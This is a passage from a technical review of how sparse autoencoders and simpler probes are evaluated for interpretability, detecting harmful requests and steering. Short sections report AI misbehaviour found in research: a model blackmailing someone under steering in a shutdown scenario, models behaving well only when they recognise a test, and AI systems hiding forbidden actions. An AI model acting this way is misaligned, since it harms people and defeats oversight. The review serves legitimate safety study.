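The latents did better on every data set, but part of the gain may come from how the score is defined. A unit gets the maximum score of 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, so a latent that is active only once in the data set scores 1. Sparse latents will benefit from this much more often than neurons. A unit that responds to three topics also scores close to 1 if its activation levels for them are clearly different, although most researchers would not call that unit monosemantic.

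Much of the overlap remained by a simpler count. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech. About 38 percent of the listed neurons were on all four lists, compared with 18 percent of the listed latents from the smaller autoencoder.

Their experiments on removing concepts suggest that the separability score measures something useful. They weakened each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept. For news topics, the model's accuracy fell by 35 percentage points more on the target than on other topics when they changed neurons, and by 60 points more when they changed latents of the larger autoencoder. Across models and data sets, separability correlated at 0.77 with how selectively such partial methods worked. When they set whole units to zero instead, latents beat neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons.

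Separability scores also need examples with concept labels, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out. They can't evaluate a latent that represents a concept nobody has labeled.

### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders, mainly on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, and evaluated them in eight ways.

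| Evaluation | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | A label predicts when a latent is active |
| Sparse probing | One latent, or a few, can detect a given concept |
| Absorption | General latents don't miss cases they should cover |
| RAVEL | Changing latents alters one fact about a thing and leaves others alone |
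| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Zeroing a few latents stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Zeroing the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact |

Most designers had compared autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. Researchers usually express the reconstruction's effect on the model as loss recovered, a score that can make a reconstruction look better than it is. If the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 2.5 with the reconstruction and is 12 with all activations at zero, the score is (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2) = 0.95. The model has become much worse at predicting text, even though its score is close to 1.

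Autoencoders that reconstructed activations better often did not score better on the other evaluations. Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK but came first on five of the eight evaluations at the usual levels of sparsity. They did not show this advantage on spurious correlation removal in Pythia 160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the concepts poorly.

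Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and label scores, but absorption got worse in nearly every design. Label scores can't detect absorption because they test one latent at a time.

No level of sparsity was best on every measure. Fewer active latents often helped interpretability, while more active latents improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise and advise against combining the results into one score.

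### How noisy the scores are

Chanin (2026) checked six of these measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, then used the spread to calculate how far apart two scores from single runs must be before the difference is likely to be real. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability, 0.035 for ordinary sparse probing with one latent and 0.004 for the newer version.

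Two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed more basic checks. Their scores could fall as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder for artificial data with known features, and it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 ordinary autoencoders. He recommends dropping both measures. Without them, the remaining evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders is their results for absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

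The remaining measures can distinguish very different autoencoders, but often not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. Many published improvements are about as small as the differences between these variants, so some may be due to the seed.

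### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if the autoencoder had learned a direction very close to it.

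When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67 percent of the variance, which many researchers would consider a reasonably good reconstruction.

Real models seem to have a few common features and many rare ones, so in a more realistic version, the most common features were present in about 6 percent of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four types now explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones.

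The feature frequencies help explain why an autoencoder can reconstruct its input so well while finding so few of the features. With this distribution, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the rarest half account for less than 1 percent. An autoencoder can therefore ignore the rarest half with almost no loss in reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues consider this an easy test because the features are independent of one another, unlike those of a real model. But it may be harder in another way, because active features may interfere with each other more in the artificial data. Those data have one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while the paper's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B had one active latent for every 14. The equal-frequency result shows that recovery was possible at the artificial data's density, at least for TopK.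 But TopK had no such advantage on real activations.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions that could learn only in part:

- In the frozen decoder version, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
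- In the frozen encoder version, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random. Training adjusts the dictionary and the activation threshold.

The best of these baselines scored about as well as normal training. It scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal training, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts (the RAVEL test). A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's features.

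These figures use the best baseline for each test, but no baseline did well on every test. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

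Normally trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The baselines therefore don't fully match normal autoencoders, though the gaps are often surprisingly small.

Part of the reason is that an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on the editing test. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, and doing nothing always leaves other facts alone. One frozen version on Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the normal version.

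The soft-frozen baseline can also learn more than its name implies. A latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction r can have the direction 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. Its similarity to a real feature can therefore reach about 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Such a latent can learn a good part of a feature, although Korznikov and colleagues are right that it is extremely unlikely to match a given feature closely. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowered the explained variance to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

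Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when the latents are active, which the encoder determines. In the frozen decoder baseline, the encoder learns freely. The baseline's good probing score therefore shows that a latent can detect a concept well even if its dictionary direction is random, but not that random latents are as good as learned ones. Neither test checks whether the direction is right, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model by adding that direction to its activations.

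Freezing the encoder is the better control for interpretability, and that baseline did much worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. Its probing score was 0.64, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained from the model's own channels at the same layer. With more than 70,000 random latents to choose from, some should match a concept by chance, but these matches did not beat the model's own channels. Normal autoencoders did beat those channels, so they had learned something about which inputs belong together.

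Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design. If the new design clearly beats the baselines on a test, its score is better evidence that it has learned real features.

### Autoencoders trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers. They then trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on the models' activations and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder with the fuzzing test.

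In the largest models, latents from random and trained models got similar scores. Scores differed more in smaller models, and an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model had also found a clear difference. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell to nearly chance.

The control points to a likely explanation. In a random model, the word "dog" still produces the same vector at the input each time. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

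Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the features are present in the same amounts, and an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more.

A latent for the word "dog" is easy to label and its activations are easy to predict, so its high score is justified. But it reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. Latents in random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

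A unit with a narrow spread may only respond to a word, which is another reason to treat the narrow spread in Takahashi and colleagues' TopK language models as weak evidence that units have single meanings.

Heap and colleagues' results show that, in large models, an average label score doesn't distinguish autoencoders trained on a trained model from those trained on a random one. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from the trained model. Anyone who uses such a score as evidence of learned features needs to report the score for a random model too.

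### Vision models

In vision, researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction and by properties of the dictionary, without asking whether people understand the latents. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the label test to images:

1. Divide each image into a grid of 16 patches and have a model write a caption for each patch.
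2. Show a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a latent, and have it describe what they have in common.
3. Give it captions from ten new images, five of which strongly activate the latent, and have it predict the activation in every patch.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

They applied this to three types of autoencoder, each trained on three vision models with three sets of photographs. The table gives the average label score for each type. A perfect score is 1, and random predictions would score about 0.

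| Type | Latents active (%) | Explained variance | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.35 |

All of the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, and none had a high label score. However, two of the three types were hardly sparse, so their low scores are weak evidence against sparse features. The ReLU version, for example, had half of its latents active. Only the matching pursuit autoencoders were about as sparse as autoencoders for language models, and they had the highest average score. Still, TopK scored lower than the much denser ReLU version, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the ranking of the scores.

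The study also compared the label score with other measures of interpretability. One, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), is the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, measured with a separate image model. The two scores did not correlate noticeably across the 27 autoencoders, although both are meant to show whether a latent has one meaning. Neither correlated strongly with reconstruction or with properties of the dictionary. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same autoencoder by choosing another measure.

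In a survey, 16 people did the same task as the language model for two latents, one for branches and one for water. Human scores correlated at 0.62 with the model's over 14 images, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.87. People gave similar descriptions to the model's but were worse at predicting the activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may lose information. A latent for a particular texture could be obvious to someone looking at the pictures but score badly because the captions don't mention that texture. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry some relevant information. But the captions, the language model or the latent may cause a low score, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

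## Tests of detecting and steering behaviour with sparse features

An autoencoder can score high on interpretability without being useful. A more direct test of usefulness is to compare sparse features with simpler tools on a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests or changing what a model writes about. The simpler tools have done at least as well on most of these tasks. Sparse features look more promising when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, but that is harder to test, and few studies have compared the methods carefully.

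### Dense and sparse probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless requests and record the model's activation x for each. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

w · x + b

is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. This probe is dense because it normally gives some weight to every number in the activation.

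A sparse probe is a classifier that uses only a few latents of a sparse autoencoder. To choose them, researchers compare each latent's average activation on two groups of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and keep the k latents with the largest differences. They then fit the classifier to those latents. A latent that averages 0.9 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones would rank above one that averages 3.0 and 2.9.

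There was good reason to expect sparse probes to do better than dense ones when examples are scarce. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so many settings will classify 20 examples perfectly, and most of them rely partly on chance patterns in those examples. A sparse probe with 16 latents has only 17 parameters to fit. But choosing the latents can also go wrong, because some of the 131,000 candidates will separate 20 examples by chance.

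### Results on 113 data sets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used the activation at the last token of each text in Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The sparse probes used 16 or 128 latents from open autoencoders with up to a million latents each.

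They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. The baselines were five standard classifiers that don't use an autoencoder, including logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear probe), nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best AUC on a separate validation set, then measured it on the test set. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with sparse probes added. This procedure imitates someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. Many comparisons of this kind are misleading because researchers try dozens of autoencoders and report the one with the best test result.

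| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Shifted test data | 8 data sets | Often worse |

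When labels are wrong or the data has shifted, validation results predict test results poorly, so the researchers compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression.

Adding sparse probes to the options can lower the average test AUC because the procedure chooses by validation AUC. Suppose a baseline has an AUC of 0.90 on both the validation and the test set, while a sparse probe has 0.91 on validation and 0.89 on the test. The procedure picks the sparse probe and loses 0.01. With ample data, it picked sparse probes for 14 of the 113 tasks. In the harder conditions it picked them for up to 40, so sparse probes often had the best validation AUC but not the best test AUC.

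At a given dictionary size, probes also had lower AUC when the autoencoder was sparser, meaning fewer latents were active per token. Dictionary size itself hardly mattered. Among eight autoencoder designs, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for sparse probes on a single data set. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, sparse probes beat last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent. But only the sparse probes could use the whole text. When the researchers added a baseline that could also use it, by learning which tokens to weight most heavily, sparse probes won 8.7 percent of the time.

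*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes repeated cases in which promising results for sparse autoencoders disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. It also cautions that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The results are therefore good evidence about classification, but weaker evidence about whether latents match real features.

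### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published similar results on a task that matters for safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful, even when the request contains a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals). Some prompts were harmful requests with jailbreaks added. Others only looked harmful, because they asked the model to do something innocent with a harmful text, such as count its words. The final test used prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks.

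A dense linear probe was almost perfect on the new kinds of prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. The best single latent couldn't separate even the training examples well. A sparse probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on the new kinds. The team had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

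Part of the problem was that the reconstruction lost information. When the team trained a dense probe on the reconstructed activations, its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. The autoencoder may also have lacked the right latents. That would fit Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data, in which most types of autoencoder missed more than 90 percent of the features. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe much. Smith and colleagues thought a mix of these causes was likely but couldn't separate them.

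Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They wrote that their own experiment would not have been enough to justify this, but other groups had found negative results on probing, unlearning and steering at around the same time. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and kept them as one tool among several.

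Intuitive arguments about what should have been easy depend on the choice of tasks, though. People can name harmful intent and illustrate it with thousands of examples, which is what a supervised probe needs.

### Finding faults in data sets

Sparse probes did help both groups notice problems in their data. When Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too, since it could have relied on the same shortcuts.

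Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a data set for telling human text from text written by ChatGPT. A latent that responds mainly to full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But the researchers could also find the shortcut with an ordinary linear probe, which scored highest on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

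Another test used CoLA, a set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it despite a "grammatical" label were ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the CoLA sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25 percent of the labels. On the sentences with contradicted labels, the single latent was more accurate than a sparse probe with 128 latents, which was more accurate than logistic regression. This is one of the better results for sparse features, but logistic regression could also find the suspicious sentences. The language models may have been too strict, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13 percent of the labels in an earlier check.

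A sparse probe splits its decision into several parts, while a dense probe gives one score. Many latents also already have labels that anyone can look up online, which is a practical advantage, but the labels can be wrong. The latent that best recognised places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, yet its automatic label described the names of researchers and scientific authors.

### Steering

To steer a model toward a concept, researchers add a direction w to its activations h while it writes:

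h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength. With a sparse autoencoder, w is the dictionary direction of a latent whose label matches the concept. A simple alternative is the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods with prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the labels of existing latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly stood for it. They gave the methods that learn from examples 144 examples per concept, half of them with the concept present.

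A language model rated every steered answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" might get 2 for the concept but 0 for fluency, so its score is 0. This matters because steering that is too strong often damages the rest of the answer. For each concept, the researchers chose the strength on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

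Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference in means at both steering and detecting concepts. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that use the same word in a different sense.

The standard autoencoder method used no labelled examples, so it could score poorly because a useful latent had the wrong label. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervision to select and label the latents, and steering on *AxBench* then came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. So at least some of the poor performance came from choosing the wrong latents, and the dictionary contained useful directions. But finding them this way requires labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders are supposed to make unnecessary. Prompting had also done better than fine-tuning in the original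 comparison.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, tested 90 autoencoders on three language models and found only a weak link between their interpretability scores and success at steering. The score is therefore of limited use in choosing an autoencoder for this purpose. It comes from the label test described earlier, which doesn't measure how a latent affects the output. Contrary to the earlier steering study, Jørgensen and Hansen found that having very few active latents may not be crucial for steering.

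Smith and colleagues also fault average label scores for counting every latent equally. An autoencoder could have thousands of rarely active latents for particular word pairs, all easy to label, while a few unreadable latents did most of the reconstruction. They recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

### Why a good detector may not change the output

A latent's encoder weights determine when it is active, but its effect depends on whether later layers use its dictionary direction. In the earlier formula for transcoders, this dependence is the factor w · d, where d is the latent's dictionary direction and w is a later latent's encoder weights.

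Suppose two latents are both active whenever the text is about something green, and a later latent makes the model write "green". If w · d is 0 for one of the two, removing it doesn't change the later latent, even though both detect green things equally well. Removing a latent that does contribute may also have little effect if others supply the same information.

The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to name the colour of grass. Two latents of a cross-layer transcoder were active on the relevant word. Similar-looking texts activated them, and both seemed to favour words for green in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

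The difference became clear from the later latents that each one affects. The latent that had no effect on the answer to the first question was connected to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

To find the important connections, the researchers multiplied each connection's strength by a measure of how its two latents are active together in real text. This gives less weight to connections like those in the one-layer transformer discussed earlier, which were large but rarely mattered. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely each was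 to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the correct latent first, and random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly favours | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus later latents it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard information, the ranking was barely better than chance, which is worrying for anyone who chooses latents for steering by their labels. The later connections helped only modestly, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

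### Finding causes that nobody has named

Supervised probes and differences in means both require someone to name a concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder produces its latents without these steps, so a researcher who sees strange behaviour can check which latents are active and form a hypothesis. This is the most plausible advantage of sparse features, though it also makes success harder to measure.

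Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered multiple-choice questions less accurately after a sentence implying that the user wanted to do harm. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly without such a sentence, but only 48.1 percent correctly with one. Using latents from a crosscoder, the researchers found that signs of harm in the text interacted with a latent for refusal, which kept certain attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that one latent raised accuracy to 93 percent.

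The intervention reversed most of the effect, which is good evidence that the latent plays an important part. But the autoencoder may not have been necessary to find it. The difference in mean activations between refused and ordinary requests might have given a similar direction, although the researchers would first have had to suspect that refusal was involved.

Sparse features have also helped researchers trace misaligned behaviour. In the May 2026 work, Anthropic tested several latents related to desperation, using a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the latents made it resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. That latent's later connections had indicated that it was linked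 to acting on desperation and not just to discussing it.

Anthropic regards this as a way to decide which latents to monitor. However, the comparison was only between latents and did not include a simpler steering direction. Strengthening a latent until the model misbehaves also shows only that the latent can cause the behaviour, not whether it does so in ordinary use.

Kantamneni and colleagues list a few other successes. One group used sparse features to find and remove bias in a classifier, and another used them to find undesirable features in a model that predicts people's preferences. A third used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and did better than the baselines when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined a single example in detail, and the quality of the baselines varied. However, suppressing latents was less effective than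 baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

Simpler tools than sparse dictionaries have proved useful in auditing new models before release, which is the most important practical setting. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by the DeepMind team, says this happened because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by a member of the DeepMind team, describes the direction as a difference in activations between two contrasting prompts. The audit strongly supports looking inside models, but it does not show that doing so requires a sparse dictionary.

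### What laboratories were using in late 2026

DeepMind's doubts led to a broader change in its team's research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working directly on safety problems, and that it measures progress by results. The team continued to work on sparse autoencoders, releasing *Gemma Scope 2* the same month.

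Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components. By December 2026, it had shifted substantially toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team now prioritises detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research.

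Some work on sparse autoencoders continues at Anthropic. In the June issue of the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026), members of its fellows programme present a version that works on averages over a whole conversation turn instead of single tokens. But researchers at the company have also developed an alternative that does not use sparse latents.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an autoencoder whose middle stage is text. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training optimizes both for accurate reconstruction. A person then reads a few sentences about the whole activation instead of a separate label for each active latent.

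Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines. However, the training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so a fluent one can still be misleading.

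In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) went back to a model's own neurons, studying a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, so the model was already fairly sparse in practice. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than any other. Descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether they would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes even vague descriptions look accurate.

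Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. They chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by what the neurons add to the output, with no extra training or labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had introduced. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

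## Tests of robustness to noise, shift and attack

Sparse features might also make models more reliable when training labels are wrong, inputs are noisy or someone is trying to fool the model. The k-winner networks described earlier were more robust to random noise than dense networks. That result is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Explanations need to be robust too. If a harmless change of wording activates different latents, a person reading them may draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

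### Learning from wrong labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, ran the most direct early test. They compared three kinds of image features:

- ordinary contrastive features, which they treat as polysemantic
- non-negative contrastive features, which the ReLU makes sparse
- the latents of a TopK sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary features

They switched a share of the training labels to a random wrong class, then trained a linear classifier on each kind of feature, keeping the features fixed. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images from ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

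| Wrong labels (%) | Ordinary | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| 20 | 61.8 | 62.3 | 64.4 |
| 40 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 62.4 |
| 60 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| 80 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 57.6 |
| 90 | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

When 90 percent of the labels were wrong, non-negative features scored 13.7 points higher than ordinary features, and autoencoder latents scored 11.5 points higher. With clean labels, the sparse features scored almost as high as the ordinary ones.

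A classifier can learn from such bad labels because the errors are spread evenly. Ten percent of the boathouse photographs are still labelled "boathouse", while each of the 99 wrong labels appears on only about 0.9 percent. The classifier can still do well if it learns what is typical of each label, but not if it memorises individual photographs. The sparse features seem to have made memorising harder.

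The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. When 90 percent of the labels were wrong, the gains were 9.2 points for non-negative features and 3.4 for autoencoder latents. Non-negative features lost 1.7 points when the labels were clean. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Width and regularisation

The sparse features don't seem to have an unfair advantage from greater numbers, because the autoencoder has 2,048 latents and the ordinary features have 2,048 dimensions. This is an unusually small dictionary for an autoencoder, and 256 of its latents are active at a time.

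Ordinary regularisation is a more serious alternative. The usual way to stop a linear classifier from memorising wrong labels is to penalise large weights and tune the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe no comparison with a classifier tuned this way.

In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested that remedy on dense features from three standard image classifiers. They used 5,000 images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset and set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images for tuning.

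| Features | Clean labels, default penalty | 40% wrong, default penalty | 40% wrong, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.6 | 61.4 | 78.6 |
| VGG-16 | 80.7 | 58.2 | 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.8 | 50.2 | 85.9 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 17 to 36 points, recovering most of the loss. Sparse features raised it by only 1.0 to 3.6 points on ImageNet-100 with the same share of wrong labels. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because they differ in the number of classes, how the features were trained and whether clean labels were used for tuning. But sparse features might add little once the classifier on dense features has a well-chosen penalty.

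Wang and Zhang also found that keeping only the directions in which the features vary most helped. Keeping a random subset of directions gave roughly 40 to 75 percent of that benefit. So giving a classifier less room to fit wrong labels helps by itself, and sparse features may work partly for this reason, whether or not each one has a single meaning.

Evidence from language models is less favourable to sparse features. In the probing tests described earlier, sparse probes were no better on average than logistic regression when up to half the labels were wrong.

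### Noisy and unfamiliar inputs

Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on clean photographs with correct labels and tested them on altered images. Some had random noise added, and others were sketches or stylised versions of the same kinds of objects. Both kinds of sparse features gave higher accuracy than ordinary features, and their advantage grew as the noise increased.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse probes often did worse on shifted text. Three of their eight test sets changed the language of the text, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two were deliberately extreme versions of grammar and logic tests.

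These results may be compatible. Noise in an image disturbs many pixels slightly, and a sparse code can ignore disturbances too weak to activate a unit. Text in another language may activate entirely different latents, so a probe that relies on a few latents can lose most of its information.

### Few examples and fine-tuning

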